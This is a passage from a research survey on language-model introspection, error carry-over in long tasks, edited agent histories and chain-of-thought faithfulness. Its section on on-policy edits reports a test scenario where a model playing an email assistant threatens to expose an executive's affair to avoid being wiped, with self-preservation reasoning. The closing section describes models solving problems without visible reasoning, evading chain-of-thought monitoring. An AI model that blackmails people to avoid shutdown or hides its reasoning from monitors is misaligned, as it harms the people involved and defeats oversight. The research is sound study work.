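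The 20 percent rate counts only detections stated in a model's output. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of detection inside Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model whose output normally denies detecting an injection. They injected a concept at 22 middle layers while the model processed a fixed first exchange, then switched the injection off and asked about it in a second exchange. The only information about the injection available in the second exchange was in the keys and values stored from the first.

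The probability of "yes" was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one, so counting answers would have shown almost no difference. The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100 percent around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

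More of this signal reached the model's answers when the researchers added a document to the prompt. The document explained how information passes through stored keys and values, and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9 percent, while the false-alarm probability rose only to 0.8 percent. If the document had merely encouraged the model to say yes, both should have risen by similar amounts.

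Other results make the signal harder to interpret. The model did about as well when the prompt falsely described the change as fine-tuning, so it evidently couldn't tell what the researchers had done. Its best balanced accuracy, 84 percent, came when the prompt combined meaningless filler text with a vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient. A model could answer that question correctly because the concept was prominent, without detecting that anyone had put it there. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document had the opposite effect, reducing accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent.

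### Detection without content

Steering a model toward "bread" makes it more likely to write "bread", so naming the concept is limited evidence of self-knowledge. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured detection and naming separately, repeating Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen claimed detection in 53.9 percent of its coherent replies but named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent.

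The models often made the same wrong guess. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detected that something was unusual and then made up what it was.

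They support this by changing naming and detection separately. When they replaced the model's "Ok" in the opening exchange with the concept's name, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4. When they stopped steering before the reply began, correct naming fell steeply, which suggests that naming depends on continued steering.

Their controls also show that a "yes" can be unreliable evidence of detection. At many layers, injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer and strength without this problem, it said that it felt as though it had hands 29 percent of the time, and agreed in 16.3 percent of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still detected its own injected thoughts more often than it agreed with these false claims,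 so a bias toward "yes" explains only part of the effect.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. Some features in the layers just after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise produce a default "no". Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. Removing the direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent. A similar default "no" could explain why Qwen's "yes" faded in its last layers, but nobody has checked whether the same features are responsible.

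Macar and colleagues also tested whether some concept vectors simply push the model toward answering "yes". In 23.3 percent of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection both when they added the difference between the two vectors and when they added its opposite. A single "yes" direction could not produce both results. Detection also depends on training. OLMo-3.1-32B could not distinguish injections from their absence until it had gone through preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

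### The sceptical reply

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026) accepts that models respond to injections but disputes what this shows. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials, so a model's accuracy cannot show which one it is detecting. The researchers added trials where they left the activations alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept.

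Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they often labelled the obsession prompts as injections too. That could have been a reasonable answer, since the only other choice was no intervention. The researchers therefore added a third option, manipulation through the text. Llama still performed near chance and favoured the injection answer, while Qwen mostly reported no intervention.

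This is good evidence that these models' reports do not identify injections specifically. It is weaker evidence about what the models detect internally. The obsession instruction is in plain view, so spotting it requires no introspection, and a model that fails to report it may not be using the answer options properly. The researchers could not test the Claude models that Lindsey studied.

One of Lederman and Mahowald's results also limits the sceptical explanation. When they made each model's first reply an out-of-place word such as "Bread" without injecting anything, neither model claimed to detect a thought. So not every irregularity leads a model to report one, although a single odd word is a much milder disturbance than an instruction to be obsessed with something.

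### What would count as evidence

The two sides disagree partly because they set different standards for introspection.

| Source | Evidence it would accept |
|---|---|
| Lindsey | An accurate report that depends on the internal state, does not come from reading the model's own output, and draws on an internal representation of that state |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | An accurate report, caused by the internal state, that an outsider without special access could not make |
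| Lederman and Mahowald | For access to content: wrong guesses related in meaning to the injected concept |
| Macar and colleagues | More reports with an injection than without one; for a substantive mechanism, more than a general push toward "yes" |
| *Can LLMs Introspect?* | Results that ordinary processing and self-monitoring would predict differently, backed by evidence of a separate monitoring process inside the model |

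Lindsey's experiments meet the first three of his four conditions on some trials, but he acknowledges that they give only indirect evidence for the fourth, the internal representation. The sceptics require something close to this fourth condition. They give the example of a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation grows too large. The rule's reports would be accurate and would depend on the internal state, but the rule would not represent that state in any richer sense. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their results do not establish this stronger kind of self-monitoring.

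Combining two of these experiments would narrow the dispute. Macar and colleagues found the gate features in Gemma 3 27B, which also failed the sceptics' three-way test. Researchers could give this model the obsession prompt and measure whether the same gates close. If the gates closed, the circuit would look like a general anomaly detector. If only injections closed them, the model would have a signal specific to altered activations that its answers don't reflect, though the sceptics would still ask whether that signal was more than an elaborate version of the simple rule.

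## How errors left in the context affect later steps

Once activation steering stopped, it had little further effect except through the words it had changed. A written error lasts longer because the model processes it again at every later step, whether or not the model has detected the error. Most experiments so far followed an edit to the end of one answer, but in a task with hundreds of steps, an error can disrupt far more of the later work.

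### A running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built a long task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total. In the main tests, it had to reply without reasoning first.

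Models were almost perfect at looking up numbers or adding two numbers when they did only one of these, but doing both while keeping a total was much harder. The researchers tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all but the two smallest got the first turn right nearly every time. Qwen3-32B, the best of them, still made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If a model gets each turn right with a constant probability p, its chance of t turns without a mistake is pᵗ. With p = 0.99, that chance stays above one half for 68 turns. For it to fall below one half within 15 turns, as it did for Qwen3-32B, p must be about 0.95 or less.

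A wrong total can spoil later ones in two ways. Suppose an editor changes the total after the second word from 57 to 67:

| Turn | Word | True total | Error carried forward | Carried forward, plus a new mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm (+88) | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach (−31) | 57 | 67 (planted) | 67 (planted) |
| 3 | doubt (−64) | −7 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | cable (−32) | −39 | −29 | −35 (new mistake) |
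| 5 | could (+25) | −14 | −4 | −10 |

If a running total is 10 too high and the model only carries the error forward, every later total is also 10 too high, even though the model's additions are correct. Restoring the right total once would fix everything after it. But the model may also make more new mistakes because its history already contains some. For example, a model that got 2 percent of additions wrong after a clean history and 10 percent wrong after a faulty one would make an average of one new mistake over the next 50 turns in the clean case and five in the faulty one. Correcting the latest total would still leave the old mistakes in the context.

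Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. To separate it from carried-forward errors, they measure turn accuracy, which counts a reply as correct if it adds the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. By this measure, every reply after the planted error in the fourth column is correct.

### Histories with planted errors

The researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, controlled what share of these were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy on turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, which they attribute to the length of the context. Accuracy on turn 100 fell further as the share of errors rose, even though the history stayed the same length.

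Larger models handled long histories better than smaller ones, but not histories containing errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a fully correct history, but their accuracy fell consistently as the share of planted errors increased. Sinha and colleagues say in one caption that this effect, called self-conditioning, grows with model size, but a model that starts near 100 percent accuracy can also drop by more percentage points.

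Their explanation is that a language model learns to produce the most likely continuation of its context, and a record full of errors is most likely to continue with another error. The same tendency lets models learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, so it would be hard to train away without losing that useful ability.

When the Qwen3 models could reason before each reply, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever share of the earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made these models pursue the right answer more and imitate their context less. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh.

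When the researchers read the reasoning, they found no references to earlier answers. That would explain the stability, but it is hard to reconcile with the definition of turn accuracy. If a model ignored a wrong total and worked out the true one, its reply would not equal the previous total plus the right number, so it should count as an error. Either the scoring was different in this test or the models used the last total without mentioning it.

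Prompting an ordinary model to think step by step did not have the same benefit. Gemma 3 models still made more mistakes after histories that contained errors, even when these artificial histories included worked steps that matched the wrong answers.

Prompting models at each turn to verify their last total, and to recalculate it from the beginning if necessary, also gave mixed results. Gemma 3 models improved in the early turns but collapsed sooner, because the checking filled their context window. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

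Shortening the history worked better. Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer when its context held only the most recent turns, and the fewer turns it held, the better the model did. However, shortening the history removes old text along with old errors, so the gain could come from removing either. The method also works here only because the last total contains everything the next step needs, which is rarely true of a proof or a programming task.

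### Wrong drafts and reasoning models

Reasoning protects a model less when the problem is harder than addition. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. They chose problems that strong open-weight models solved only some of the time, and took the failed solutions from those models. The table gives accuracy in percent on 13 problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and 132 science questions from GPQA Diamond. The researchers tested the closed models only on competition mathematics.

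| Model | AIME, no draft | AIME, one wrong draft | GPQA, no draft | GPQA, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 66.8 | 49.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 57.6 | 34.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 47.0 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7 | 20.2 | 47.8 | 27.1 |

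Scores fell a great deal for the open-weight models but only a little for the closed ones, whose losses are uncertain because there were so few test problems. Across four competitions, GPT-5's results with one wrong draft in its context ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 6.

Qwen3 reasoning models thus performed well despite a hundred wrong totals in the context, but a single wrong draft hurt their performance. The most likely reason is that a reasoning model can redo an addition with near certainty, while its own fresh attempt at a hard question is unreliable, so a plausible wrong argument can mislead it. Even when told that the draft was wrong, the models still had large performance losses on nearly every task.

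Recognising the error did not reliably help either. When Cheng and colleagues kept only the runs in which a model had correctly rejected the incorrect draft, the Nemotron models returned to or near their usual accuracy, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its own. In Game of 24, a puzzle in which a player combines four numbers to make 24, the models' new solutions were closer in structure to the rejected draft than solutions they wrote without seeing it.

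Wrong answers can mislead a model even without any reasoning. *Pigeonholing* (2026) added randomly chosen wrong options to the context for GPQA questions. The seven open-weight models became easier to mislead as the wrong answers accumulated. They also became more confident after seeing answers, even wrong ones, which could make them less likely to check for mistakes.

Cheng and colleagues tried cleaning the draft before the model used it. On GPQA, Qwen3-32B scored 22.7 percent with the raw draft and no instruction to check it, and 27.0 percent after revising the draft itself. When it first wrote a general strategy without the draft and then kept only the draft's steps that fitted the strategy, it scored 58.4 percent, about the same as with no draft. Some of that gain may come from the new strategy itself. Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again after rejecting a draft.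 Its accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5 to 40.6 percent on AIME 2024 but only from 18.8 to 20.7 percent on AIME 2025, and it made less use of correct drafts.

### When added text breaks a counter

An average over whole turns can hide which part of a task has failed. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored each part of a 400-step ledger task separately. Each message contains a record with a short code, two numbers and a random token. The model replies with a count of the records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the token. If the code has appeared before, it reports a duplicate instead. The model was a compressed version of Qwen3-8B with thinking off, and Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two machines.

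Without extra text, the counter was correct on all 8,000 steps on both machines. Serval then put a block of extra text before each new record. The block appeared only in the current message, not in the history. The table gives results from one machine. "Local errors" are mistakes in the code or the sum.

| Text before each record | Runs with a counter error | Local errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 0.77% |
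| Irrelevant prose and made-up codes | 20 of 20 | 0.58% |
| Codes already seen | 20 of 20 | 0.57% |
| The task's rules, repeated | 6 of 8 | 0.69% |

Irrelevant text made the counter wrong on 5,072 of 8,000 lines (63 percent), while the model copied codes and added numbers about as well as before. The slight apparent improvement in these local tasks could be due to chance, and the data from the other machine are compatible with an increase in local errors of up to 62 percent. The effect on the counter was still far larger in every run.

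The added length is unlikely to have caused the counter errors, because the irrelevant block made the prompt only about 14 percent longer at step 100, and the unmodified runs had none even at step 400. Adding a list of codes already seen reduced errors in spotting duplicates, but it still broke the counter in every run. In a later test over 200 steps, the real list and a list in the same format with codes that never occurred each broke the counter in 19 of 20 runs.

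The damage lasted because the model took each count from its own previous line. To test this, Serval made one counter value 10 too high around step 100 and added nothing else. Between 16 and 20 steps later, the counter was still exactly 10 too high in all 20 runs. The model only carried the error forward. It kept adding 1 correctly, and one wrong value among a hundred right ones did not lead to new mistakes in the counter. However, the counter is much simpler than Sinha and colleagues' running total, so this result does not rule out self-conditioning in harder tasks.

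A line giving the exact count before each message returned the counter to the correct value within two steps in all 20 runs. In the test with irrelevant text, again over 200 steps, no run with this line had a counter error, compared with 15 of 20 without it and 19 of 20 with neutral text of the same length. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of 15 runs, 5 never recovered, 1 recovered only briefly, 4 recovered but later made errors again, 4 stayed correct to the end, and 1 had too few steps left to judge. The reminders came from a program that knew the true count, which a real system would have to get some other way.

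### Removing failed attempts

If earlier errors harm later steps, deleting them should help. Feng, Kempe and colleagues tested this within single chains of thought in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025). They used 80 chains from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B, all of which had ended in a wrong answer to a competition mathematics problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked where the model had tried an approach that it later abandoned.

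The researchers then restarted the model with the text up to the end of the failed attempt, with the attempt cut out, or with a short summary in its place. They did this for the first and the last failed attempt in each chain and generated eight continuations each time, 11,520 in total. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the correct answer.

| Model | Failed attempt | Kept | Removed | Summarised |
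|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | First | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Removing a failed attempt raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt biases later steps, even after the model has abandoned it.

Selecting chains because they failed probably exaggerates the effect. If a chain's chance of reaching the right answer varies randomly as the model writes, that chance will, on average, fall toward the end of the selected chains. Restarting from any earlier point would then raise accuracy, even if the deleted text had done no harm. Researchers could test how much of the gain comes from this selection by cutting an equally long stretch of ordinary reasoning from the same chains, or by removing failed attempts from chains that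 ended correctly.

Comparing removal with summarising avoids the problem, because both continuations start from the same point in the chain. Adding a summary of the first failed attempt lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy by 6.9 points, and the loss in the other three comparisons was 1 to 2 points. Merely mentioning a failed approach can therefore lower accuracy, but the clear evidence comes from one of the four comparisons.

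### Altered steps in agent tasks

Deleting a mistake from a chain of thought removes it completely, since the chain exists only as text. An agent (a model that acts through software tools) also changes files, bookings and databases, and editing its history does not undo those changes.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimate that agents kept building on their own mistakes in 20 percent of failures on GAIA, 33 percent on WebShop and 48 percent on ALFWorld. They acknowledge that such judgments are subjective.

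In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tracked the effects of single altered steps in newer closed models. Outsiders cannot edit these models' hidden reasoning, but they can edit the record of actions that an agent receives. In the first experiment, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by querying tools. The researchers paused 319 runs about two thirds of the way through, after the agent had saved a wrong value. They edited the history but not the saved plan, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continue for up to 24 steps. The score is the share of the next two or three unfinished or wrong entries that the model got right.

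| History that the model received | Entries right |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Neutral note added | 50.6% |
| Note added that identifies the error and gives the correct value | 65.8% |
| Wrong action rewritten as the correct one | 43.7% |

Rewriting the action lowered performance by 6.4 points, even though the rewritten action, like the truthful note, contains the correct value. A model that simply copied values from its context should have done better with either edit. The rewritten entry accounts for 2.3 points of the loss. An obvious explanation for this part is that the model has no reason to revisit an entry marked as done, while the plan still holds the wrong value. The other 4.1 points come from entries that the edit didn't change, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for them. They also note that the edits differ in more than truthfulness, since the note is a message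 from the user and the rewritten action looks like the agent's own.

Their second experiment varied the history and the database independently. On 65 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, they stopped an agent just after it changed some data. They then kept or undid the change, and showed the next model either the original success message or a failure message. The table gives the percentage of whole tasks that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 completed in 1,040 continuations.

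| Message in the history | Change undone | Change kept |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5 | 48.9 |
| Failure | 45.4 | 38.5 |

False success messages and false failure messages both lowered the completion rate. After a false success message, the two models repeated the missing action in 53 percent of continuations, compared with 10 percent after a true one, so they often did not treat the message as true. After a false failure message, a model sometimes repeated an action that had already worked. In tasks where the action had added a database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51 percent of continuations, compared with 4 percent after a true success message.

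The researchers repeated the test with six more models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6. In six of all eight models tested, how much a success message helped clearly depended on whether the change was really there. GPT-4o-mini showed no clear dependence and repeated the action more than half the time, whichever message it received. Part of the effect may come from the wording, because the failure message stated outright that no data had changed, while the success messages were ordinary confirmations.

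## What an artificial edit can and cannot show about ordinary reasoning

Many of the edits described so far inserted text that the model would almost certainly not have written at that point, such as a passage about the abolition of slavery in the middle of solving an equation. When the model responds with "Wait, hold on", it is reacting to an interruption, which reveals little about how one ordinary line of algebra affects the next.

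An artificial edit can distort a model's response in either direction. The model may ignore an odd sentence even though a more natural one with the same meaning would have changed its answer. An odd sentence may also prompt the model to check its work when it otherwise wouldn't have. Both effects can occur even if the model doesn't recognise that someone else wrote the text.

### Sentences the model could have written

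*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from the reasoning before it. An off-policy edit is text the model would not plausibly have written there, such as a handwritten sentence or one taken from a different context. To make an on-policy edit, the researchers use resampling, in which they cut the reasoning just before the sentence they want to replace, let the model write many alternatives from that point, and keep one with the meaning they want.

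The examples come from a scenario in which a model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. The emails reveal that Kyle, the new chief technology officer, plans to wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Models sometimes threaten to expose the affair.

- **On-policy:** A model speculated that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. The resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative." The model then turned to warning the board about the risks of the shutdown.
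- **Off-policy:** A model noted that only Kyle could start the wipe. The handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this." The model went on discussing Kyle's keycard as if nothing had happened.

An off-policy edit can be free of errors. In one of von Recum and colleagues' harmless edits, a different model wrote a correct next step and was told to use the first person and phrases such as "I need to". Whether an edit is off-policy is also a matter of degree, since the original model might have written a simple correct step in almost the same words.

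Macar and colleagues compared the two kinds of edit in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that might deter the model by raising doubts, ethical concerns, consequences or alternatives, suggesting a pause, or questioning the approach. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, came from other models, or came from the same model's reasoning in another run. On average, all three types changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing by close to zero. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar at influential and random positions in the chain.

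The researchers also classified the model's immediate reaction to each insertion, using the 128 characters on either side of the inserted text. Each cell gives three percentages: insertions that had no effect, insertions that the model acknowledged without changing its plan, and insertions that led it to change its plan.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
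| Handwritten | 24.5 / 10.7 / 64.7 | 14.0 / 7.5 / 78.5 | 9.2 / 26.2 / 64.7 |
| From another model | 26.1 / 9.7 / 64.2 | 25.7 / 3.8 / 70.5 | 24.2 / 25.9 / 49.9 |
| Same model, another run | 27.6 / 10.3 / 62.0 | 17.8 / 4.5 / 77.8 | 22.5 / 28.9 / 48.6 |
| Resampled | 11.4 / 21.1 / 67.4 | 7.1 / 5.5 / 87.4 | 32.3 / 12.6 / 55.1 |

Macar and colleagues explain the weak results by saying that models often ignore off-policy sentences or quickly overwrite them. The table only partly supports the claim that models ignore them. In the blackmail scenario, off-policy sentences shifted the plan almost as often as resampled ones did. The difference in outcomes between the two must therefore arise later, either because the model returned to its old plan or because the shifts went in different directions. In one printed example, the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?" led the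 model to consider reporting Kyle's affair to colleagues, which the question was not meant to encourage.

Resampled sentences may also work better because they are more specific. "However, that's speculative" responds to the idea just before it, while "I'm not sure about this" could follow almost anything. The researchers also had an AI agent write insertions with access to the model's probabilities for them, but these were still less effective than resampled sentences, so making a sentence probable is evidently not enough. It would be useful to also test handwritten sentences that directly address the preceding idea.

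The local results follow a different pattern in mathematics, where resampled sentences were the most likely to have no effect and handwritten ones the least likely. But resampled sentences also scored highest for the size of the local change (3.84 on a scale from 0 to 5, against 3.49 for handwritten ones), so the two measures disagree. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context, which is plausible because "I'm not sure about this" can prompt a recalculation almost anywhere. They limit their main claim to decision-making tasks. Most of the recovery experiments used mathematics, science or logic problems, so that claim is not a reason to discard them.

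### How much a sentence matters

Resampling can also measure what a sentence contributes when nobody inserts anything foreign. Macar and colleagues removed a sentence, had the model continue 100 times from that point, and kept the continuations whose first new sentence had a different meaning. They then compared the outcomes with those from continuations that kept the original sentence:

importance(S) = Σₐ q(a) × ln(q(a) / p(a))

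Here p(a) is the probability of outcome a with sentence S in place, and q(a) is its probability with S replaced. The outcomes range from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. The sum is the KL divergence, which is zero if replacing the sentence makes no difference. With only two outcomes, blackmail or not, a fall in the blackmail rate from 90 to 50 percent would give an importance of 0.51, and a change from 50 to 53 percent would give about 0.002.

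A sentence can predict the answer almost perfectly and still have little importance in this sense. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B screened résumés for interviews. When it wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the candidate 99 percent of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the interview rate by 1.9 to 7.5 percentage points across seven résumés, apparently because it shifted the reasoning from whether to hire the candidate to whether to interview him.

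Removing a sentence once may understate its importance, because the model can write the same idea again a few lines later. The researchers therefore searched each new continuation for the sentence most similar to the one they had removed. If it was similar enough, they resampled from that point and searched again. A sentence's resilience is the number of removals needed before the idea stops reappearing.

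Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Macar and colleagues then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the removed idea never returned. Self-preservation statements scored 0.001 to 0.003, while sentences that formed a plan scored higher. They conclude that statements about survival have little causal effect on blackmail in this scenario.

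The high score for planning is partly an artifact of the method, because a continuation that never again mentions threatening Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever the removed sentence contributed. The near-zero score for self-preservation is more convincing, because selecting continuations this way would tend to raise a score.

### A hint that outlasts its removal

Influence can also be spread over many sentences, so that no single edit would reveal it. Macar and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)," to a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation. They chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points, and for each they selected a reasoning chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

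They then transplanted the first sentence of the reasoning chain to the same question without the hint and had the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, and so on to the end of the chain. The more of the chain they transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint's influence thus persisted in the reasoning after the hint was gone, and the model did not immediately backtrack from it.

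The researchers call this "nudged reasoning". They think the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, rather than simply making the model settle on an answer and invent an argument for it. Across all their chains, "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often when the model had seen a hint.

The gradual rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers selected chains that ended in the hinted answer. Any chain that ends in a given answer will lead to that answer more often as more of it is transplanted, whether or not it was written with a hint. Transplanting unhinted chains that reached the same wrong answer would show how much of the rise comes from the hint. The drop in "Wait" does not depend on this selection.

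The experiment also shows that text from another context can be influential if there is enough of it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) supports this with a more drastic transplant. It paired the prompt for one decision with the first 10, 50 or 90 percent of the reasoning from another, then forced the model to act immediately. In 396 mismatched pairs, the action that matched the transplanted reasoning received 60 to 67 percent of the probability on average, while the one that matched the prompt received 13 to 17 percent. The effect was probably larger because the model had no chance to correct the mismatch before acting.

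### Steps with backups

An edit can also fail to change the answer because other steps contain the same information. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, tested this on five open-weight models, using mathematics problems that the models usually could not solve without reasoning. They changed one step at a time in four ways:

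- They deleted it.
- They replaced it with "Let me think..." and dots.
- They paraphrased it.
- They replaced its activations with an average taken from other contexts.

Nikankin and colleagues then had the model answer immediately. In the vast majority of cases, none of the changes meaningfully affected whether the answer was right. The model had no room for further reasoning, so it could not have repaired the damage by writing the step again. They attribute the result to redundancy in the chain.

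Removing many steps shows how much of a reasoning chain is redundant. The researchers first cut each chain at the earliest point from which the model could reliably answer, which kept 34 to 64 percent of the steps on average. They then deleted steps one by one in random order, undoing any deletion that left the model unable to answer or made the remaining text too improbable. This left 22 to 33 percent of the shortened chain. When they instead chose deletions by how strongly each step influenced later ones, 18 to 31 percent of the shortened chain remained, or roughly 7 to 19 percent of the original.

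These figures probably overstate the redundancy of an average chain. Nikankin and colleagues first removed steps that stated the answer, then discarded any chain that no longer led to it, so the remaining chains were those with enough support for the answer in their other steps. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, this left 938 of the 2,808 correct chains on the larger problem set.

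Redundancy makes it harder to tell whether a single step is useless. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls a step "decorative" if it has minimal causal effect on the model's answer, and tests this by making small random changes to the step's numbers. By that definition, a correct calculation could count as decorative if another part of the reasoning provides the same result. The paper reduces this problem by also changing numbers in the surrounding steps.

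The effect of an edit also depends on how hard the task is for the model. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by altering one step, deleting everything after it, and having the model continue. This also deletes any later repetition of the original step, so the model has fewer places to recover it from than when a step is changed inside a complete chain. The models tended to ignore the altered step on tasks that were easy for them and to follow it on harder ones. A finding that single edits rarely matter may therefore not hold for problems near the limit of a model's ability.

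### Edits that change what they measure

Researchers at Brown University raise a more basic objection. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, argue that an edit can change the mechanism it is supposed to reveal. They had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the working runs:

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

Researchers changed the second of two copies of 511 to 611 and checked whether the model's next total became 641. Across 256 problems, the model followed this kind of change only 21.1 percent of the time. When they changed both copies, it followed the change every time, so it was able to use the written number. The disagreement between the two copies seems to have led it to rely on other information, probably the original numbers in the question.

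To test this, Kang and colleagues recorded the model's attention patterns on 20 unedited problems and forced the model to use them on the edited ones. The model then followed the changed number 73.3 percent of the time. With patterns recorded from edited problems, it did so only 14.7 percent of the time, so imposing a pattern from another problem does not by itself explain the increase. The researchers conclude that the model normally relies on the written number but shifts its attention when an edit introduces an inconsistency.

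They looked for a signal that might trigger the shift. Subtracting a vector associated with doubt raised the rate from 21.1 to 56.6 percent, while subtracting random vectors of similar size had no meaningful effect. However, the average difference between edited and unedited activations barely pointed in the direction of the doubt vector. The doubt vector can evidently affect how much the model relies on a number, but the model may not normally use it to mark an inconsistency.

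When the model could continue freely after an edit, it usually corrected the error openly. Human annotators sorted 60 continuations:

| What the model did | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the error explicitly | 73.3% | "Wait, 112 + 100 = 212" |
| Carried the error through to the answer | 3.3% | 252 + 175 ends as 827 |
| Added a step that made the error harmless | 10.0% | "252 + 500 - 325" |
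| Reached a wrong total, then stated the right one | 13.3% | A total of 601, then "So the sum is 901?" |

Kang and colleagues use these results to criticise a common test of faithfulness, which treats a correct final answer after a planted error as a sign that the written reasoning had no influence. A model that openly corrects the error also gets the right answer, but it is plainly using its reasoning. The correction is part of a new chain of reasoning caused by the edit, so it does not show how the model would have reached its answer without the edit.

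The attention experiment has a similar weakness, because combining one problem's attention pattern with another problem's numbers creates a state the model would never reach by itself. The results were also less clear at other steps. Where the model first repeats the final sum, it followed the edit less often under both kinds of imposed attention than when its attention was free. And a model can probably add three-digit numbers without writing anything, so it has an unusually good alternative to using the edited text. The study is good evidence that an edit can make a useful step look as if it has no effect, but it does not establish how often this happens in longer reasoning. The opposite error is also possible. Kang and colleagues cite work by Makelov and colleagues (2024), who showed that manipulating a normally unimportant representation may activate a dormant pathway and change the output.

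### Problems solved without writing

Editing a model's written reasoning can only reveal the role of the reasoning it writes down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes.

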